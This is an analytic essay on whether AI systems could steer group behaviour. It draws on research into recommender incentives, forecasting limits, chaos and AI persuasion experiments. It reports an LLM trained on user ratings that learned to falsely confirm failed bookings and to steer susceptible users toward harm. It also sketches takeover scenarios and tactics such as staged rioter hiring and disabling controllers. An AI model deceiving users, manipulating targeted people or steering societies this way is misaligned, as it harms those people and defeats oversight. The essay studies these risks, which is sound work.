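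An intern in the story argues that the machine will have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. A mathematician replies that ordinary training makes no such choice, because it only moves each forecast closer to what happened last time. In the example of the depositors, if the machine starts by forecasting 40%, nobody withdraws and the forecast moves towards 0%. If it starts at 60%, everybody withdraws and the forecast moves towards 100%. Both forecasts end up equally accurate, so the bank's survival depends on where training happened to start. Sometimes training never settles on a forecast. For example, if drivers avoid any road that is forecast to be busy, the forecast can alternate between busy and clear forever.

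An economist in the story compares the machine's internals to a prediction market, in which many strategies gain influence by predicting better than the rest. If one strategy can bring about an event its competitors didn't expect, it will gain influence relative to all of them. Competing forecasters may therefore benefit from surprises that only one of them foresaw, even though a lone forecaster benefits when events are predictable. Demski did not endorse any of his characters' views, and said the ending was partly meant to suggest that none of them was right.

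### Which training methods find the incentive?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested part of this argument experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive to steer is present if steering would raise the score, but it stays hidden unless training reveals it, meaning that a capable learner with enough experience would come to act on it.

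One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to change the world for its own later benefit. Such an agent ought to defect every time.

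Under ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side and the algorithm regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this loop, many populations learned to cooperate. Past cooperation raised an agent's later scores, so the algorithm copied agents that had cooperated, even though no agent's own learning rule accounted for future rewards.

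A simple method called Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so most rounds in which it cooperated followed another round of cooperation and therefore brought a high reward. The algorithm attributed that reward to the current move, although the previous move had produced it.

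A company can run an outer loop by hand. If it tries twenty versions of a recommender and keeps those with the best figures after three months, it selects for any effects on users that improved those figures, even if each version learned only to predict the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing readers a topic raises their interest in it, and that readers who like the top article come back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. Population-based training caused extra change only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity to change their audience.

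The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's actions went to the learner that replaced it. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Other simulated recommenders have behaved similarly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) found that one learned to polarise users with its early recommendations because it could then please them more reliably. In all this work, the researchers decided how easily the simulated users would change, so the results don't show how far a recommender could shift real people's tastes.

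### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can often infer from a conversation what kind of person the user is. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

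In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings if the model told them this, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users came for something like therapy and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to take drugs, steal or become violent. The model was doing this within a few rounds of training.

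The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, and hinted in those users' descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and to treat the rest properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, presumably because those tests seldom resembled a conversation with a susceptible user.

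Remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Adding safety examples made little difference to the therapy model, even when they formed up to 75% of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped falsely confirming bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

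The model showed few signs of hostility. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answers, but the ratings were enough to produce this advice without any wish to harm anyone, let alone gain power.

A milder form of the problem has occurred with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

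Williams and colleagues' model influenced one user at a time and gained nothing from what users did to each other. But during training it learned, without being told to, to identify a rare kind of user from indirect clues. Someone trying to start a riot or a cascade also has to pick out a few people, such as the one whose threshold is 1.

### How much could one firm steer?

Krueger's recommenders had no competitors. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, worked out how competition affects what a firm can gain by steering. A firm's performative power, P, is the largest average change it could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

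P = the maximum, over algorithms f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) describes a person as they are now, for example by the hours they spend on a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) describes the same person as they would be if the firm switched to algorithm f. The distance between the two measures how much the person would change, and E denotes the expected value. The researchers proved that a firm that only learns from existing data has a loss at most 4LP above the optimum, where L measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. A firm with no performative power (P = 0) therefore gains nothing by steering.

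If people divide evenly among several firms, each firm can directly influence only its own share. In the bank example, suppose depositors react to the average forecast of several equally trusted agencies, and each agency publishes whatever scores best given what the others publish. Two or three agencies would all still announce certain failure. Four would each publish a 90% chance of failure, ten would each publish 72%, and a hundred would each publish about 67%.

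Competition has removed the reason to steer, but two thirds of the banks still fail. The forecasts have moved to the stable point rather than back to the original 20%. Hardt and colleagues proved a general version of this result for many firms with the same objective, and also showed that firms regain the full power of a monopoly if they collude.

In another of their models, two firms are enough to reduce performative power to zero. Two lenders offer identical loans, and applicants can improve their credit records at some cost. Every applicant goes to the lender that demands less, so both lenders lower their requirements until they just break even. Neither can then make applicants do more. The result depends on people being able to leave a firm that treats them worse. A depositor can choose which forecaster to read, but not which one other depositors read.

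In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the quantity that Hardt and colleagues had defined, using web search. They gave 85 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months. The top Google result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one. On pages where Google showed a shopping box, the combination of added advertisements and boxes and a move down one place reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

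Whichever result came first got the most clicks. A search engine that judged its rankings by clicks would therefore have found support for every order tested, even those the researchers had made up. The participants were few and were personal contacts, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for results that moved down two places.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used the 66% to make a rough estimate of market power. They supposed that a price-comparison site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. To be cautious, they also cut a fifth from the effect of moving the site. Under these assumptions, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. A search engine with the same influence over its own users, but which supplied only 10% of the visitors, could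 redirect about 4%.

This calculation assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's. That is reasonable for searches, which people make alone, but not for the crowds, conventions and bank runs that matter most here. In Centola's naming game, a committed quarter of the players could get most of the others to adopt the name it preferred. A firm with a modest share of users might similarly change a group outcome, even if its market share seems too small to do so.

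### From clicks to a society

The effects so far come quickly, as a click, a rating or a year's bank failures. Training would have to provide much more to produce a system that steers a society over many years.

Rewarding performance can encourage a system to steer people only if its score depends on people it has already influenced. A model that learns once from a fixed archive can't raise its score by changing readers, because the archive stays the same. Its influence can affect its score if it learns from live use or from simulated people who react to what it does.

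Training must also credit an early action with a benefit that comes much later. The outer loop in Krueger's news simulation selected recommenders every ten steps. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, which is still far shorter than a ten-year campaign, and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They blamed unstable training, and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improved.

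The shortage of examples may be harder to overcome. A platform with 100 million users can show different things to different people and compare their clicks within a day. But to learn by trial and error how to change a national norm, it would have to compare whole countries, of which there are about 200, and wait years for each result. Testing on randomly chosen people within a country would help less, because the people it targeted would influence those it hadn't.

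Short-term steering can greatly change a society if it continues long enough. Krueger's simulated readership shrank to one type of reader, although no recommender planned that far ahead. But such a system moves people towards being easy to predict or please, and it would bring about a particular election result only by coincidence.

A capable model might instead learn politics and strategy from books and shorter tasks, then plan over years without having trained on any task that long. It would not need to experiment on 200 countries. But a reward for clicks or accuracy would no longer be enough to explain why it steered people. It would need a long-term goal, either from a human client or as an accident of training, and its plan could work only if group behaviour is predictable over those years.

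## How far can group behaviour be predicted and controlled?

To steer a society, an AI must be able to find an intervention that works, which is the skill premise. Finding one was easy in Granovetter's square, where an observer who knew all 100 thresholds could see whom to hire or lead away. With a real crowd, market or electorate, it depends on how predictable people are as well as how clever the AI is.

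### Room above human skill

Grace describes two kinds of task that leave an AI little room to do better than people. People already do the first kind almost perfectly. A machine can't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than the best humans, and nobody will design a fork that is twice as good. The second kind becomes intractable just beyond what people can do now. An AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than meteorologists do, however intelligent it is.

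AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares how much room three games leave for a machine to outperform humans. Tic-tac-toe leaves none because it is too easy. Chess leaves plenty, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, but a machine could still beat a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most unpredictable parts of the table.

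Steering a group, like playing chess, involves opponents. Grace expects a lot of room for better performance in competitive tasks, where even a small advantage over an opponent can be valuable. But if group behaviour is also hard to predict in the way pinball is, a far more intelligent player may see only slightly further ahead.

### Errors that grow

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who investigated chaos for AI Impacts, argue that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors in what an observer knows about the present grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and multiplies by g at every step, it reaches e × gⁿ after n steps. A forecast that becomes useless when the error reaches size E therefore lasts for

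n = log(E / e) / log(g)

steps. Because of the logarithm, making the first measurement ten times as precise adds only a fixed number of steps.

In pinball, the error in a forecast of the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Suppose the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 25 millimetres, roughly the width of the ball.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the forecast fails |
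|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.3 |
| A millionth of a millimetre | 10.6 |
| The width of an atom (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) | 12 |

Measuring ten million times as precisely lets us predict only ten more bounces. At the scale of atoms, quantum uncertainty prevents measurements from getting much more precise. Weather simulations reach their limit at about ten days, after which historical averages predict better.

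Heninger and Johnson were responding to stories in which an AI takes over the world through a chain of events that starts with one remark to its keeper, which changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets. They argue that such a plan would fail because some link in the chain would be unpredictable. They also doubt that an AI could manipulate a person by testing messages on a simulation of that person's brain. Groups of neurons can behave chaotically over less than a second, so the simulation would soon diverge from the original. The AI might have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as humans do.

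A manipulator of groups doesn't need to predict what each person will do. A search company can predict roughly how many people will click on the top result without knowing which people will. Such predictions are reliable when people decide separately, but less so when they watch each other, because one person's whim can then spread.

Heninger and Johnson's case is weaker for whole societies. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds that some of the clearest evidence of chaos in interactions between people comes from traffic, where flow rates can be chaotic. Studies have also reported chaos in financial markets, where it is hard to distinguish from noise.

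Granovetter's crowd poses a similar difficulty, though it is not chaotic in the strict sense. Because the outcome may depend on one person's threshold, a mistake about that person can ruin the plan. Suppose a manipulator knows only that the thresholds of 100 people were drawn at random from 0 to 99. If he does nothing, all 100 people join the riot in about 3% of such crowds. Hiring one rioter raises this to 9%, hiring five raises it to about half, and hiring ten raises it to about 92%. He may therefore need to hire more rioters than if he knew each person's threshold, but ten would usually be enough.

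### Patterns that vanish

AI Impacts suggests that markets are better understood as "anti-inductive" than as chaotic. In an anti-inductive system, discovering a pattern tends to end it.

Suppose a company's shares rise by 2% every Friday. A trader who notices this buys on Thursday and sells on Friday. As others copy her, their buying raises Thursday's price and their selling lowers Friday's, until the difference no longer covers the cost of trading. The pattern disappeared because other people learned about it, so better measurement would not bring it back. The first trader still made money before it disappeared, so a better forecaster can stay ahead by continually finding new patterns.

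People follow conventions such as driving on the right more regularly when they learn about them. Elections fall somewhere between markets and conventions, because parties study what worked for their opponents but may wait years for the next chance to use it.

### Does intelligence pay off less over long horizons?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply similar reasoning to planning. A sophisticated model can easily beat a simple one at predicting events in the near future, but further ahead, uncertainty grows until neither can do better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge when it is finished, such as software or a bridge design, and much less in running a company or a country. In their view, an AI with long-term plans would have to compete with people who use AI for all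 the short-term work.

For evidence, they turn to the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
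| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the table doesn't fit their account perfectly, since the heads of large firms score well above the heads of small ones even though they presumably have to plan further ahead and for more people.

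AI Impacts accepts that intelligence may bring diminishing returns in unpredictable fields, but argues that making the best decisions there can still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply. The Swedish scores may also reflect a shortage of people with both high intelligence and charisma. If chief executives need both, firms will choose some who are less intelligent than the average doctor, even if more intelligence would make every one of them better at the job. The scores also compare only humans with each other, and a mind far outside the human range might gain much more than the table suggests. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

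Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about social manipulation, arguing that superior intelligence helps little in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But a person can get the bone by offering the dog something it likes better, which another dog is unlikely to think of.

### What researchers have measured

The song experiment let researchers watch the same market develop eight times. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th out of 48 among visitors who chose alone, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown"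 would become a hit, because the worlds differed only in who happened to arrive and when.

In 2016, Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues, including Watts, tried to predict how far links would spread on Twitter. They had extensive data on the content, the people who posted it and how their earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. In their simulations, even slight uncertainty about how appealing a post was prevented perfect prediction.

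Prediction gets easier once a cascade has started. Justin Cheng and colleagues reported in 2014 that after seeing the first five shares of a photograph on Facebook, they could predict with about 80% accuracy whether its number of shares would roughly double, compared with 50% for a guess. Their accuracy improved when they had seen more shares.

Individual lives have been hard to predict too. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had data on more than 4,000 American families from the child's birth onward, with almost 13,000 variables for each family. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a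 simple model with four variables.

These studies tested particular methods on particular data. A system that reads people's messages every day would have information that surveys don't collect. It would still face the problem seen with "Lockdown", where the outcome depended on accidents that happened after the market opened.

### AI forecasters in 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human forecasting and persuasion are already close to the "irreducible error", the part that comes from chance and can't be removed. They made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against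 their own interests. They admitted that the prediction was not yet precise, because it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

AI has since caught up with the best humans at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, small enough to be chance. Four of the ten humans still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

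ForecastBench, which tests both AI systems and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), has produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

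Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans, so AI merely matching them doesn't refute the prediction. AI may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or it may be about to pass the best humans as it did in chess. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that there is a limit to how well social systems can be predicted, but that nobody knows where it is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, warns against mistaking a human limit for a natural one. It gives the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. But traders and voters, unlike proteins, may change their behaviour in response to a prediction.

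Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term, and many are about figures in regularly updated datasets. Success on these is weak evidence that an AI could plan a ten-year campaign.

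Markets are harder to beat than individual humans. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and gives forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed the results of 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat that price. On the squared-error penalty used in the bank example, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster could improve on a busy market's score by at most about 0.01 to 0.03. But in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander believed people who reported that their AI systems were beating prediction markets and the stock market. If they were, the anti-inductive argument suggests that their profits will shrink as competitors buy similar systems.

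A manipulator also has to predict the effects of his own actions, such as what would happen if he started a rumour about a bank, as well as which banks will probably fail. Banks may fail more often after rumours simply because people spread rumours about weak banks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that such causal questions are harder to test, since nobody can observe the same bank both with and without the rumour. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts whom Alexander consulted thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters at these. The institute's researchers are testing causal forecasts in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

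Forecasters can also go badly wrong when events have little precedent. Alexander points out that in summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but AI solved one within months. Manipulators and their rivals could find a new method of manipulation just as hard to assess in advance.

### Steering without foresight

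Critics of the chaos argument reply that control often depends on feedback rather than long-range prediction. A good pinball player watches the ball, hits it when it comes within reach and tries to keep it where its path is easier to predict, without calculating twelve bounces ahead.

The manipulator who knew nothing about individual thresholds could do something similar, as long as he could see how many people were rioting. Instead of sending ten rioters at once, he could send one, wait until the riot stopped growing and then send another. In Granovetter's model this always leads to a full riot, and on average it takes only five or six hired rioters. Cheng's results suggest that a manipulator could use a similar approach online, starting many small cascades and putting his effort into those that were growing.

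Heninger and Johnson accept that chaotic systems can be controllable. AI Impacts says that to control one, the controller must be able to influence the things whose small variations grow, and must correct each deviation before it gets too large. People can influence the weather to some extent by seeding clouds, for example, but controlling it would take new adjustments every day. Someone trying to change a national norm would find it much harder to make corrections in time, because the feedback may take years. Repeated interventions also give other people more chances to notice him.

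Some systems can be made predictable, so they need less correction. Rapid vibration can hold upright a double pendulum that would otherwise swing chaotically. Traffic engineers design roads to keep cars moving smoothly. A manipulator who could change a group's rules, such as a committee's voting order, might also have less need to predict its members.

But other people can use feedback too. If the police lead away one rioter each time the manipulator sends one, before anyone else reacts, the riot never grows. The police don't need to understand his plan or be as intelligent as he is, but they do need to act quickly and watch the right thing. Readers of the news site, for instance, were much better at undoing planted downvotes than planted upvotes.

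A more capable manipulator could first disable the controller, for instance by getting the police sent elsewhere. He could also aim for an outcome that the group would maintain, like the new name in Centola's game, so that other people's choices would correct deviations for him.

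## How strongly have AI systems moved people and groups so far?

Part of the skill premise is that an AI could influence the people it chose to target. Researchers have studied this mainly by having an AI system talk to one person at a time and comparing that person's opinion before and after. They know much less about influence on groups, for which most of the evidence comes from simulations and counts of fake accounts.

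### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade as a profession or a sport. Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

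The human persuaders included random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment used canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

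| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their results did not improve significantly. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

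The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all types of persuader, those who made more claims moved people further. Since the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

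Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up. This makes it harder to tell persuasion from manipulation. Offering someone facts to check is persuasion, but few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. An AI could move from persuasion to manipulation without changing its manner, simply by getting its facts wrong.

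In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that this comparison overstates the AI's ability, because decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about larger donations.

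Most of the change in people's opinions did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This decay is a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to change a country's politics by conversation alone, but less so to someone trying to start a bank run, who may need people to stay persuaded for only an afternoon.

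### Voters and an unsuspecting forum

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested AI persuasion during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, chiefly by offering relevant facts and evidence. Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Rand, reports a shift of 3 to 10 percentage points among voters who had favoured the other side. The researchers measured what people said about the candidates, not how they voted.

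Simon also describes what is probably the largest public study of AI persuasion, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed several hundred political issues with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by an average of about 10 points out of 100, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade and telling it to fill its answers with facts each made more difference. Tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and background added little.

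This last result bears on the old fear that a system could study a person's internet activity and work out exactly what to tell them. So far, AI systems seem to persuade more by giving people a lot of information than by knowing about them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did learn to pick out susceptible users, but it practised on simulated users and was rewarded for pleasing them.

Researchers in Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the researchers' AI accounts, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's human users. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry.

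When OpenAI had paid people to rate arguments that the same model wrote for similar posts, the model ranked only at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, but the comparison suggests that laboratory tests can underestimate AI persuasion as well as overestimate it. Ethics rules normally forbid researchers to let a model invent a life story for itself, but they wouldn't restrain a manipulator. But the forum gave the AI one great advantage, because everyone who posted there had asked to hear the other side.

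### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Few people ask a chatbot to change their mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a company could change people's views by secretly telling its chatbot to promote a policy while they used it for other things.

Researchers built an assistant that resembled the commercial ones and gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly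 argued against their view.

| Measure of the shift | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert hints. The overall effect of the hints was barely statistically significant, and the one-point change in support for the monthly payment could easily have been due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

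One reason is that many people never encountered the argument. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. This was after the researchers had tried to make the subject come up more often by adding an economics story and suggested economic topics to the app.

Assigning people to the stealth group raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those conversations, the effect on each person reached was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The shortage of openings therefore accounts for a factor of two in the gap between stealth and open persuasion. The remaining factor of five must come from something else, such as the brevity of the hints or the time that had passed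 since people read them.

Both probably contributed. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect also seemed larger among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, though Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

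A side experiment suggests that attention matters more than secrecy. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which quietly favoured social media for some of them and gave others a balanced view. The bias shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. This effect was five times that of the hints about basic income, and participants had been using the assistant for only a few weeks.

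Even the restrained hints made users in the stealth group somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or continue using it. They still trusted it as much as the others did and used it about as often during the study.

A determined company might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, without training it to persuade, and their participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. In an electorate of a million, one percentage point is 10,000 votes, more than the margin in some close contests.

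### Who is listening?

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Laboratory studies pay people to read what the AI writes, but outside the laboratory the AI competes with everything else on a person's phone. Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

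The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign but would not give it control of an election.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign in the November 2026 American midterm elections sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and that only 1.7% of them responded. Of those who responded, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters contacted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If one in ten of those long conversations had changed a vote, the campaign would have gained 17 to 34 votes.

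Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the response rates, because results depart from polls for many reasons and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements also lack the back-and-forth that gave AI its advantage over the debaters.

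AI had less effect on the 2024 elections than some people had expected. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed it. AI systems have become more persuasive since then, so the 2024 elections are only a rough guide to what they can do now, but the midterms suggest that people's attention was still hard to get.

Tadepalli calls laboratory persuasion "easy mode" because subjects volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. Linch gives more weight to real-world events than to the experiments, and places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. He defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and changing what a whole society believes. A 14-minute chat about a policy can't test these abilities.

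These explanations apply to an AI that has to attract an audience. A system that controls what people see, such as a search engine or a video recommender, already has their attention. Tadepalli's argument excludes such systems and covers only the direct communication of information and opinions, which is what the studies measure. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' search experiment, moving a result down one place cut its clicks by almost half, without anybody having to read an argument.

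### Faked agreement

A manipulator may not need long conversations if he can make his view look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI swarms will be able to do this far better than older networks of fake accounts. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied voices, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older bots tended to repeat each other, which made them easier to spot.

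Their main concern is what they call synthetic consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and give more weight to agreement between people who seem unconnected. A swarm could express the same view in many communities at once, so the view would seem to have arisen separately in each.

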